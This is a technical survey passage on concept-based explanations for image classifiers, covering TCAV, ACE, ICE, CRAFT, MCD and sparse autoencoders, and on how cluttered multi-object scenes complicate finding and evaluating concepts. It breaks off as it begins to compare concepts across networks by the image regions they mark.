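# Concept-based explanations of image classifiers in cluttered, multi-object scenes

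## What a concept explanation is and what clutter changes

Concept-based explanations describe what an image classifier has learned using visual concepts that a person could name, such as "wheel", "head" or "grass". In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) define a concept as a feature of an image that natural language can express. Their examples are "head" and "green", and the term also covers whole objects and textures. Researchers look for each concept inside the network, usually as a direction in the space of its internal activations. This search tends to work well on collections of similar images. Mikriukov and colleagues could name every concept they extracted from celebrity faces but only some of those from everyday scenes. It is hard to establish whether clutter itself causes the difference, partly because "clutter" and "interpretable"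 can each mean several things.

### Inside the classifier

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. Given a photograph of a city street with a yellow taxi at the kerb, a cyclist passing it, a small dog on the pavement, and trees, asphalt and sky around them, it might give "taxi" the highest score. The network computes the scores from the pixels through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones.

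Each layer of a convolutional network has multiple channels, each of which detects one pattern. A channel's feature map is a grid of numbers recording how strongly its pattern appears at each position. For example, if a channel responds to round dark shapes, its feature map for the street scene would peak at the taxi's tyres and the bicycle's wheels.

A layer with C channels on a grid of height H and width W therefore outputs C × H × W numbers, which are commonly read in two ways. A patch-level vector contains the values of all the channels at one grid position and describes one small region. An image-level vector contains the average of each feature map over all its positions, which gives one number per channel for the whole street. Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the photograph into patches at the start and keep a vector for each. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual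 Concepts* (2026) divides a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into a 16 × 16 grid, which gives 256 patch-level vectors of 768 numbers each. Each patch is 14 pixels wide, so the dog might fill four of them.

Averaging preserves the fact that something wheel-like occurred but loses where it occurred. Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025), in *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, point out that keeping the patches does not by itself solve this, because many methods then pool them into one unordered collection. Much other work does not use patches. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) concerns concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first score each concept and then derive the label from those scores. Most such models for natural photographs start from a single encoding of the whole image. The four that *AnyBottle* (2026) uses for comparison output one number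 per concept per image and no location. For the street, such a model could give "wheel" a high score without linking that score to the taxi or the bicycle.

### Heatmaps and concepts

A heatmap colours the pixels of one photograph by how much they influence the classifier's output. On the street photograph, it might highlight the taxi's front wheel and bumper. The viewer still has to guess whether the classifier is responding to the round shape, the black rubber, the yellow paint above the wheel or the strip of road below it.

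*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows the same gap with a bird, a Northern Flicker. The heatmap highlights its head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but doesn't show whether colour or shape decided the classification. Heatmaps for other birds also nearly always highlight the head or upper body. The paper's method traces the output back through one channel at a time, so that each channel gets its own heatmap, shown with example images in which that channel mattered most. This separates the Northern Flicker's single heatmap into "red spot" and "black eyes" at the head and two kinds of "dots" on the torso, with the dotted texture contributing most. Other methods label concepts with words directly. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026), each concept comes with a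 heatmap and a name such as "pointy ears".

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that shows how badly heatmaps can mislead. The researchers added captions to photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks on versions with different proportions of wrong captions. Testing the networks on photographs without captions gave an approximate ground truth, which showed that for cabs all four relied more on the picture than on the caption. Fifty crowd workers then looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and rated how much the picture and the caption had each mattered. Across the three classes, they identified the more important one 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two heatmap techniques and an artificial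 cue, but it shows that a heatmap can appear to locate the important pixels accurately and still leave people no better than chance at judging which concept mattered more.

### Concepts that people specify

The same paper introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which remains the standard example of a method in which a person chooses the concept in advance. An analyst uses it to test whether wheels matter to the label "taxi" as follows.

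1. Collect photographs of wheels and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues sometimes managed with 30 pictures of a concept.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the numbers at one chosen layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface through the layer's activation space, and the vector at right angles to that surface, on the wheel side, is the concept vector *v*.
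4. For each taxi photograph *x*, work out whether a small step along *v* would raise or lower the taxi score.

With *f(x)* for the layer's activations and *h* for the rest of the network up to the taxi score, step 4 is a directional derivative:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the fraction of taxi photographs for which *S(x)* is positive, so it does not measure the size of the effect.

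Even two random sets of photographs yield a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep the concept only if the scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of a network they examined, this test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras. The choice of layer also matters, because linear classifiers could separate colours throughout the network, while objects and people became easier to separate in later layers.

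The original concept vector has an entry for every channel at every position, so a wheel at the lower left and a wheel at the right count as different patterns. Mikriukov and colleagues average over positions first, which leaves one entry per channel, so their vector does not depend on where the wheel is.

The vector for a concept depends on the example images used to compute it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) computed TCAV vectors for 32 concepts from each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20K and Pascal. The average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was below 0.1, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, although the linear classifiers told the concepts apart well in both collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is the different make-up of the collections,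 since dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of those in ADE20K. Backgrounds may also be a cause. If most of the wheel photographs also show asphalt, the linear classifier can use the asphalt, and the "wheel" vector will tilt towards it. *ConEx* (2026) cuts the concept out of its surroundings before computing the vector, on the ground that the background in whole example images dilutes the direction.

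### Concepts found without labels

Concept discovery finds directions before naming them. An algorithm takes the network's activations on many photographs, without concept labels, and returns directions that recur in them. A person then looks at the regions where each direction is strong and tries to name it. This avoids the need for concept labels, which are expensive. Kumar and colleagues add that labels may also bias the explanation, since an analyst who tests only "wheel" and "yellow" will not learn that the network relies on road markings.

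The drawback of discovery is that the directions it finds may not match a word. From a collection of street photographs, the algorithm may return "wheel", or it may return a blend of wheel, kerb and shadow. Most of the debate about cluttered scenes concerns discovery for this reason, though the asphalt in the wheel photographs shows that concepts specified by people can have the same problem.

### Three questions inside "interpretable"

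A concept can be called "interpretable" because people recognise it, because it marks the right region, or because the classifier uses it, and each of these properties needs its own test.

Whether a concept is recognized depends on the viewer, who looks at the images or regions where it is strongest and either finds a name for it or doesn't. Achtibat and colleagues named two concepts "red spot" and "black eyes" this way, and they say the names rest on their own subjective understanding. Another viewer might have called both "eye".

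Enlarging the grid of concept strengths to the size of the photograph and keeping the positions above a threshold gives a concept mask. Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well this mask matches an outline that a person drew. It is the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. If the "wheel" mask covers 300 pixels, the drawn wheel covers 400, and they share 200, the IoU is 200/500, or 0.4. *CFM* (2026) calculates its "locality" score by taking the IoU of the best-overlapping concept for every labelled thing in every image, then averaging these values. The best concept may change from one photograph to the next, so the locality score can be good even if no single concept matches wheels in every photograph.

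*Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) uses a different check, blanking out the pixels around a part and recording whether the concept's score falls. If the "wheel" score stays high after the wheels are gone, it must be coming from somewhere else in the street. This is stronger evidence than overlap of what the concept score depends on, but it doesn't show whether the taxi score depends on the concept.

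Kumar and colleagues call the last of these faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation allows one to reproduce the classifier's outputs. TCAV does something related by using a derivative to test whether a step towards the concept would change the label's score. Achtibat and colleagues found that the images which activate a channel most are not always the ones for which the channel matters to the result, so they select examples by relevance to the output instead. In the street photograph, a channel for dogs may respond strongly but contribute nothing to the "taxi" score.

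A concept can have some of these properties and lack others. Viewers may easily recognise "tree", and its mask may follow the trees exactly, while trees have no effect on the taxi score. A blend of yellow paint and wet road may strongly affect the taxi score even though nobody can name it. Kumar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the simplifications that make an explanation readable also make it less faithful to what the network computes. A finding that clutter harms concepts is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these properties got worse.

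### The image collections

Most of the evidence comes from seven datasets. A single-object image has one dominant object, while a multi-object scene has several objects and a varied background.

- CelebA contains 202,599 photographs of celebrity faces, which Mikriukov and colleagues describe as homogeneous. It is single-object.
- CUB contains photographs of birds in 200 classes, with points marking the position of body parts. It is single-object.
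- ImageNet, in its usual version, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes with one label each. Researchers treat it as single-object, which is only roughly true.
- PartImageNet adds outlines of parts such as "head" and "tire" to about 24,000 ImageNet photographs from 158 classes. He, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *PartImageNet*, discarded every image with more than one object whose parts they could annotate, so it is single-object by construction.
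- Places365 sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as "bedroom" or "corn field". The label names a place, and the images typically show many objects.
- COCO consists of everyday scenes in which people have outlined each instance of common objects. It is the usual example of a multi-object dataset.
- COCO-Stuff covers the same scenes. Caesar, Uijlings and Ferrari (2016), in *COCO-Stuff*, labelled the pixels of 164,000 COCO images with 91 classes of "stuff", meaning shapeless material such as grass and sky, to go with COCO's 80 classes of "things".

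In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found that 33.3% show more than one of the 1,000 classes and 3.8% show none. Earlier relabelling efforts put the share with several labels between 11% and 22%. The figure depends on how thoroughly annotators search each image, and Volkov and colleagues eventually told theirs to mark only what stands out on first viewing.

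### What "complex scene" can mean

In its simplest sense, clutter means more objects per image. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) reports an average of 3.5 object categories and 7.7 individual objects per COCO image, compared with fewer than two categories and about three objects in ImageNet's detection set. Only 10% of COCO images contain a single category, compared with more than 60% in ImageNet. These counts exclude "stuff", such as the asphalt, trees and sky in the street photograph.

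Contents can also vary from one image to the next, which Mikriukov and colleagues call semantic diversity. This is a property of a collection of images, and it does not necessarily rise with the number of objects in each image. A fixed camera above the street would produce thousands of crowded images with similar contents, while a thousand portraits of different animals would vary far more, even with only one object in each.

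Images also differ in how they frame objects. Lin and colleagues call a picture "iconic" when it shows one large, centred object from a standard angle, and they tried to avoid such pictures when building COCO. A search for "dog" tends to return iconic pictures, so they searched for pairs such as "dog + car", which usually returned pictures with many other objects too. As a result, COCO's objects are smaller on average. When an object detector of the time, trained on the simpler PASCAL VOC images, was tested on COCO, its average precision fell from 29.6 to 16.9, which Lin and colleagues attribute to partly hidden objects amid clutter. A small dog is a more specific problem for concept methods because it supplies only four of the 256 patch-level vectors.

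Finally, some objects usually appear together. Taxis are usually on roads, and a method given only images that contain both has little basis for separating them. Caesar and colleagues regard such regularities as useful for recognition, since a metal object in the sky is probably an aeroplane and one in the water is probably a boat, but the same regularities can mislead an explanation. Kim and colleagues found that "arms" mattered more to a network's "dumbbell" label than the other concepts they tested, consistent with an earlier finding that the network's generated image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it. This problem can arise with only two objects, and the more reliably objects occur together, the less semantically diverse the scenes are.

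Studies often change several of these at once. Moving from CelebA to COCO brings more objects, more varied contents, less uniform framing and different sets of objects that regularly appear together. In their comparison, Mikriukov and colleagues also extracted five concepts per layer from 100 face images but ten per layer from 300 COCO images. All three of their networks were object detectors, which locate objects as well as label them, and all were trained on COCO, so the face images came from outside the training data. They also kept only COCO images containing a person whose bounding box covered at least 20,000 pixels, which removes many of the small figures that make COCO hard. To isolate the effect of the number of objects, an experimenter would have to add a second object to the same photographs, leave the first at its original size and position, and extract the same number of concepts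 from the same network.

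## How concepts are found inside a trained network

Concept discovery begins with a large table of numbers. A researcher runs a set of photographs through the classifier, stops at one layer, and writes each activation vector as a row of a matrix *A*. The discovery method then looks for a list of concept vectors, which form the rows of a second matrix *W*, and for weights *U* that combine those vectors into something close to every row of *A*:

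$$A \approx UW$$

Suppose row 12 of *A* describes the patch over the taxi's front wheel. If the concepts were cleanly separated, row 12 of *U* would have a large entry for "wheel", a smaller one for "asphalt" and zeros elsewhere. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) point out in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* that even clustering fits this scheme, because putting a row into one cluster gives it a weight of one for that cluster and zero for all the others.

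Methods differ in what a row of *A* represents (a segment, a crop, a patch or a whole photograph) and in which weights they allow. Both choices involve assumptions about what photographs look like. ACE, ICE, CRAFT and MCD date from 2019 to 2023 and have mostly been replaced, as most work from 2025 and 2026 uses sparse autoencoders. But these older methods still serve as baselines, and their assumptions about images are still in use.

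### ACE: clustering pieces of photographs

In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) wanted to keep using the TCAV score without needing anyone to collect example photographs. Their method, ACE, starts with a trained classifier and 50 training photographs of one class, such as "police van".

1. Cut each photograph into segments with SLIC, a fast algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Do this three times, asking for 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that the pieces range from whole objects down to textures.
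2. Resize each segment to the network's input size, with grey filling whatever lies outside it, and record its activations at one late layer.
3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors.
4. Keep the 40 segments closest to each centre, and drop clusters that are too rare.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, with its segments as the examples of the concept, and rank the clusters by it.

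Fifty photographs yield about 7,250 segments, of which at most 1,000 survive the fourth step. The rule for dropping clusters matters most for cluttered scenes. ACE keeps a cluster if its segments come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many segments as photographs. Asphalt appears in almost every picture of a police van, so ACE keeps its cluster but drops grass that appears in only one picture. In effect, ACE treats a piece of a scene as a concept when it recurs across the class, then uses the TCAV score to test whether the concept matters to the classifier.

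For police vans, the lettering "Police" scored as important and the asphalt as unimportant, as one would hope. For "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs of the class and found a jersey in 48. Across 100 ImageNet classes, removing the five top-ranked concepts made the network misclassify more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

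Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE can produce incoherent concepts. Segmentation can return pieces that are meaningless or that mix several textures and objects, clustering can group the wrong pieces, and segments that are close together in activation space may not look alike to a person. Incoherent concepts were rare and never reached the top five for any class. ACE can also return duplicates. It found wavy, calm and shiny ocean as three separate concepts with similarly high scores, and Ghorbani and colleagues could not tell whether the network distinguishes them. They suggest tuning the segmentation for each class, since a natural scene may contain fewer concepts than a city scene.

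Later researchers raised further objections. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) observe in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that SLIC doesn't use the network, so its boundaries need not follow anything the network responds to. Resizing also discards each segment's scale and can distort its proportions. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2023) argue in *CRAFT* that the grey filling may bias the activations, and they object that each segment can belong to only one cluster. A segment of the street photograph that covers half a tyre and some wet road has to go in the "tyre" cluster or the "road" cluster, and can shift that cluster towards the other.

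### ICE: factorising the activations

Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, runs whole photographs of one class, instead of segments, through the network and uses each position of the last feature maps as a row of *A*. For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, that layer is a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 channels, so 100 taxi photographs give 4,900 rows of 2,048 numbers. With ten concepts, *W* has ten rows of 2,048 numbers and *U* has 4,900 rows of ten.

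Each column of *U* holds the strength of one concept at every position in every photograph. Reshaping the column's 49 entries for a single photograph back into a 7 × 7 grid gives a map of where the concept occurs. Zhang and colleagues rescale this map from 0 to 1 and threshold it at 0.5 to get a concept mask.

The version of ICE they recommend uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which looks for the two matrices with the smallest total squared error and allows no negative entries:

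$$\min_{U \ge 0,\ W \ge 0} \lVert A - UW \rVert_F^2$$

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) suits networks whose activations are never negative. Its results are also easier to read because it only adds concepts together. It can describe a patch as "wheel plus asphalt" but not as "wheel minus asphalt", which principal component analysis (PCA) allows. Zhang and colleagues compared NMF, PCA and k-means by feeding the activations rebuilt by each method through the rest of the network and measuring how much its outputs changed. PCA preserved the outputs best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst, but people found PCA's directions the hardest to recognise.

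This check is why ICE has "invertible" in its title. ACE cannot be checked this way because it discards most of the segments and cannot rebuild the activations from the rest. At the last layer, the network only averages over positions and takes a weighted sum, so the importance of an ICE concept to a class is the concept's vector multiplied by the class's weights. This importance is the same for every photograph.

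Fel, Picard and colleagues criticise ICE for finding localised concepts, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as two different concepts. This seems inconsistent with the procedure Zhang and colleagues describe. Once the grid is flattened, a row of *A* contains no information about its position, and similar activations get similar weights wherever they occur.

### How many concepts to ask for

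NMF requires the number of concepts to be set in advance. Zhang and colleagues tried every multiple of five from 5 to 50 and found that more concepts preserved the network's outputs better. With 30 or more, the approximation could replace the original final layers with a 2 to 5% loss in accuracy. They used ten concepts in their study with people.

With NMF, changing the number of concepts can change the concepts themselves as well as the level of detail. NMF computes a new set of vectors each time, so a "wheel" vector from a run with ten concepts may have no exact counterpart in a run with 25. PCA keeps the earlier directions unchanged and adds new ones.

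ACE used 25 clusters and CRAFT uses 25 concepts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) call these numbers arbitrary in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. *FACE* (2025), a more recent method built on NMF, also fixes the number in advance. Some researchers use the data to choose the number. For its k-means baseline, *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) uses an elbow curve, a plot that shows where extra clusters stop helping much. This gave 1,000 clusters for patch-level vectors and 50 for image-level ones. With a fixed count, a class photographed against plain backgrounds gets as many concepts as a class photographed in crowded streets, so the count itself can distort a comparison between simple and complex images.

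### CRAFT: crops, recursion and a different measure of importance

CRAFT combines parts of ACE and ICE. It starts from the photographs that the network classifies as, say, "chain saw", including those it misclassifies, because Fel, Picard and colleagues want to explain the network's mistakes too. It cuts random crops from these photographs, enlarges each crop to the input size and averages its activations over all positions. Each crop becomes one row of *A*, and NMF then finds 25 concepts. The crops don't need ACE's grey filling, but they still have to be rescaled.

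For "chain saw", the main concepts appeared to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk, and only the first two are parts of a chain saw. The network also classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT traced this error to two concepts that looked like dirt and ski pants, which people clearing snow tend to wear. Objects that merely accompany the labelled one can thus appear as concepts, and the classifier may well be using them.

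Each row of *U* describes a whole crop, so it does not show where in the crop a concept appears. To locate concepts in a new photograph, CRAFT keeps *W* fixed, solves for the photograph's non-negative weights, and traces each weight back to the pixels. It can use ordinary heatmap methods for this because Fel, Picard and colleagues worked out how to differentiate through the factorisation.

The "recursive" part of CRAFT's name refers to how it splits concepts that people can't interpret. A classifier has to bring images of the same class together by its last layer, and different concepts can merge in the process. When a concept looks like a blend, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights for it and factorises their activations again, this time at an earlier layer where the concepts may still be separate. Participants in the accompanying study tended to find the resulting sub-concepts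 a better fit than the original concept.

CRAFT also replaces TCAV's measure of importance. A derivative describes only a tiny step, and derivatives in large networks are noisy, more so at layers further from the output. CRAFT instead multiplies each concept's weight by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, and records the class score *Y*. After many repetitions it computes the total Sobol index of concept *i*, a quantity from the statistics of sensitivity analysis:

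$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Here *M<sub>i</sub>* is the random multiplier for concept *i*, and *M<sub>∼i</sub>* represents all the others. The numerator is how much the score varies, on average, when only concept *i* changes. If "blade" affects the score only when "engine" is also present, the index for "blade" includes that interaction. On more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their Sobol index lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV score, so the Sobol index was the better measure of a concept's influence.

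In both this method and ICE, finding the best non-negative factors is NP-hard, meaning no efficient exact method is known. Solvers therefore fix *W* and solve for *U*, then fix *U* and solve for *W*, and repeat until they converge on a solution. That solution may be only locally best, and others may fit just as well. Fel, Picard and colleagues saw little variation between their runs but say that nothing guarantees this.

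### MCD: concepts with several dimensions

All of these methods represent a concept as a single direction, along which it can only get stronger or weaker. But a wheel's appearance also varies with viewing angle and lighting. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore define a concept as a subspace, the set of all combinations of several directions, and use as many directions as necessary for each concept.

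MCD starts from patch-level vectors, as ICE does. It approximates each vector with a combination of as few of the other vectors as possible. Vectors that help to rebuild one another go into the same group, even if they are far apart. PCA then finds the main directions within each group, and these directions span the concept. MCD treats the orthogonal complement, the subspace left over outside all the concepts, as an additional concept.

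Any activation vector then splits in exactly one way into a part for each concept, provided the subspaces do not overlap, which they never did in the experiments. Write φ for the averaged activation vector of a photograph, φ<sup>l</sup> for its part in concept *l*, and *w* for the weights of the class. For *n* concepts plus the leftover,

$$\phi \cdot w = \sum_{l=1}^{n+1} \phi^{l} \cdot w$$

The class score, minus its constant term, equals the sum of the contributions from each concept plus a leftover. For example, a taxi score of 10 might break down into 5 from bodywork, 3 from wheels, 1 from road and 1 from the leftover. Vielhaben and colleagues call this the completeness relation. It is exact when only averaging and a weighted sum follow the chosen layer, so in practice they use the last layer before those steps.

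The relation is easy to overrate, because it would hold just as exactly for badly chosen subspaces, with the leftover absorbing whatever they missed. A separate score measures how much of the class's weight vector lies within the discovered concepts:

$$\eta = 1 - \frac{|w^{\perp}|^2}{|w|^2}$$

The vector *w*<sup>⊥</sup> is the part of *w* in the leftover subspace. Vielhaben and colleagues add concepts until η reaches a target, so the number of concepts can differ from class to class. This is better than fixing the number at 10 or 25, but someone still has to choose the target.

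On ten ImageNet classes, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach η = 0.5, while one-dimensional PCA directions needed 146.7. The MCD explanation is much shorter, but each of its concepts had 44.2 dimensions on average, or roughly 212 in all. The comparison also calls the PCA version ICE, although Zhang and colleagues had argued for NMF over PCA. The result therefore doesn't show how many concepts the recommended form of ICE would need.

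On a photograph of a golden retriever, MCD separated the head from the fur, but the methods restricted to perpendicular directions did not. For the police van, the concepts looked like windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings, and tyres, and most of the background fell in the leftover part. Grouping the patches with k-means gave fewer concepts, 2.7 per class, but they covered broad areas and were hard to tell apart.

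How well a given number of concepts covers a class also depends on the network's training. With five concepts for "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for one ResNet50 and 0.49 for another with the same architecture but a newer training procedure. Because η can differ this much without any change in the complexity of the images, a comparison of simple and complex images has to use a single network.

Grobrügge and colleagues point out that MCD's evaluation never measured whether people could understand the concepts, so their own version starts from better image segments.

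### Sparse autoencoders

According to *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), sparse autoencoders had become the most widely used tool for this kind of decomposition by 2026. *CBM-Bench* (2026) evaluates five concept bottleneck models with discovered concepts. At least two of them use sparse autoencoders, while one still uses the older approach of cutting images into segments and clustering them with k-means, much as ACE did.

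A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on a larger scale than ACE, ICE or CRAFT. Researchers usually train one on a whole image collection instead of a single class, and its dictionary contains hundreds or thousands of latents, often more than the layer has channels. They use such a large dictionary because of a theory called superposition, which holds that networks store more features than they have channels by letting the features overlap. Individual channels would then be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features, and the latents should separate those features.

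An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths *z*, one per latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* and *c* are constant offsets. The columns of *W*<sub>dec</sub> are the concept vectors, so they do the job of the rows of *W* in NMF. Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce the loss

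$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too small, each vector will be a mixture of many latents, and if it is too large, the SAE will lose information that the classifier may need.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents on 100 million patch-level vectors from DINOv3, a vision transformer. Each photograph supplied 256 patches, and about 379 latents were active per patch on average. That is 2% of the latents, but far more than the number of things a person would name in a small square of a photograph.

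The main variants change how the SAE enforces sparsity or how it organises the dictionary:

- TopK keeps the *K* strongest latents for each vector and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of vectors, so a vector that needs more latents can take some of the allowance of a simpler one.
- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, below which it stays off.
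- Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, in which the first few latents have to rebuild the vector on their own, then a larger group, and so on.

The nesting is a response to feature splitting, where one concept breaks up into several narrower latents. It encourages general concepts to appear near the front of the dictionary and more specific ones further back. *CFM*, one of the models in *CBM-Bench*, has six groups, the smallest with 65 latents and the largest with 4,442.

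Beattie and colleagues compared their SAE with older methods on the labelled scenes of ADE20K. They fitted each method on ImageNet, then looked for the single latent, cluster or component that best detected each ADE20K class. They counted a class as found if this best match had an average precision of at least 0.3, where 1 means that every patch of the class ranks above all other patches. The SAE found 26% of the classes, compared with 8% for PCA, 8% for a method related to NMF and 3% for k-means.

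K-means also had 16,384 clusters, so the number of candidates cannot explain the gap between it and the SAE. Its clusters were purer than the SAE's latents when judged by their 16 strongest patches, but they seem to have captured a few clear cases of a class and missed the rest. A Matryoshka version of the SAE found 40% of the classes with only 6.5 active latents per patch, although it reconstructed the activations much less accurately. Better reconstruction therefore does not necessarily produce more recognisable concepts. Even at 40%, most of the labelled classes in these scenes had no good match.

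### One vector per patch or one per photograph

An SAE can be trained on patch-level or image-level vectors. Image-level training is the usual practice for vision, according to Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026). For instance, *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses one vector per photograph from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Chiaburu and colleagues train on patches instead, as does *ConceptScope* (2025). To describe a whole photograph with a patch-level SAE, Chiaburu and colleagues take each latent's highest strength across all patches.

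An SAE's sparsity limit applies to the whole image or to each patch, depending on which it encodes. With TopK and *K* = 32, an image-level SAE represents everything in a street photograph, from the taxi to the sky, with 32 active latents. A patch-level SAE uses 32 for each patch, and different patches can use different ones.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained image-level SAEs on both bird portraits and COCO scenes, mostly with *K* = 32. They chose this value because CUB bird photographs have an average of 32 labelled attributes. It may also suit COCO, but they did not base it on COCO's scenes.

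Low reconstruction error and a sparse code do not establish that the latents are concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues list the conditions that SAE research commonly aims for: more latents than dimensions, nearly perpendicular directions, and few active latents at once. They argue that a dictionary can meet all these conditions and still not match anything a person would recognise.

The assumption that each concept has one direction is also in doubt again. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues group an SAE's directions into blocks and let the method select whole blocks, which revives MCD's idea in a form that can be trained on large collections. On artificial data made by adding up known shapes, the blocks recovered 93 to 97% of the variation in each shape, while a TopK SAE recovered about 53% because it split the shapes between latents. In DINOv3 the blocks typically had two to four dimensions, far fewer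 than MCD's 44. On a photograph of a rabbit, an ordinary SAE latent marked the face, while a block also distinguished the nose from the eyes by their positions within the block.

The table lists what each method assumes about the contents of an image. Few of these assumptions appear in the papers in this form; most follow from how the algorithms work.

| Method | What one row of *A* describes | What it assumes about an image's contents |
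|---|---|---|
| ACE | A segment, resized to fill the input | Each segment shows one concept, colour boundaries separate concepts, and important concepts recur in many photographs of the class |
| ICE | One position in the feature maps | The contents of each position are a sum of a fixed number of concepts that photographs of the class share |
| CRAFT | A random crop, averaged over its positions | Crops contain the class's 25 concepts in different proportions, so that NMF can tell them apart |
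| MCD | One position in the feature maps | Each position belongs mainly to one concept, which can vary in many ways, and different concepts occupy separate subspaces |
| SAE on patches | One patch | A patch contains few of the concepts in a large shared dictionary, and each concept has a single direction |
| SAE on whole images | A whole photograph | The entire scene contains few of the concepts in the dictionary, however many objects it shows |

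## Comparing concepts by the image regions they mark

Each discovery method returns a list of vectors for one layer of one network, so a researcher who runs it on two networks will want to know which vectors, if any, represent the same concept. This matters for cluttered scenes because agreement between networks is some evidence that a concept is real. If three networks with different designs all yield a vector for "legs", those vectors are unlikely to be artefacts of a single factorisation. Mikriukov and colleagues built a measure of this agreement and applied it to images of celebrity faces and everyday scenes.

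### Why cosine similarity only works within one layer

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so it needs vectors of the same length. A concept vector from a late layer of ResNet50 has 2,048 entries and one from a late layer of MobileNetV3 has 960, and there is no rule for matching their entries.

Concept vectors from two networks cannot be compared directly even when they have the same number of entries, because a network can store its patterns in any order. For example, two networks might each have a layer with only two channels. In network A the first channel responds to wheels and the second to grass, and in network B the order is reversed. The "wheel" vectors are then (1, 0) in A and (0, 1) in B, so their cosine similarity is 0, although both networks represent wheels equally well. A's "wheel" vector and B's "grass" vector are both (1, 0), so their similarity is 1.

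The arbitrariness goes beyond the order of the channels. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) multiplied the activations of a 256-channel layer in AlexNet, an early image classifier, by a random rotation *Q*. If the later layers begin by undoing the rotation, the network gives the same output for every photograph, yet every concept vector in the layer has new coordinates. The axes produced by training are not random, since single channels matched 80% fewer distinct concepts after a full rotation. But two separately trained networks need not have the same axes.

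Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2024), in *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks*, use cosine similarity only for vectors from the same activation space and require a common space, such as the input image, for all other comparisons. Even within one layer, latents with similar directions can affect the output differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), Li trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of a vision network, changing only the random seed, and paired their latents by direction. Li then removed each latent in a pair separately and compared the changes in the network's output on COCO images. Across three settings, the two changes were close for 12% to 70% of the pairs.

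A pair can fail this test because its two latents point the same way but respond to different parts of the image. At the layer itself, the mismatch between what the two latents contribute is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where *c* is the cosine similarity of their directions, *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths, and *ρ* measures how well their strengths agree from patch to patch. With identical directions and equal overall strengths, *c* and *r* are both 1. If *ρ* is then 0.5, the mismatch is 1, as large as the first latent's whole contribution. Li's limit for a good match was 0.25, which in this case requires *ρ* to be at least 0.875.

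### From vectors to masks

Two networks may share no axes, but they can look at the same photographs. Mikriukov and colleagues use this to compare a concept in one layer with a concept in another:

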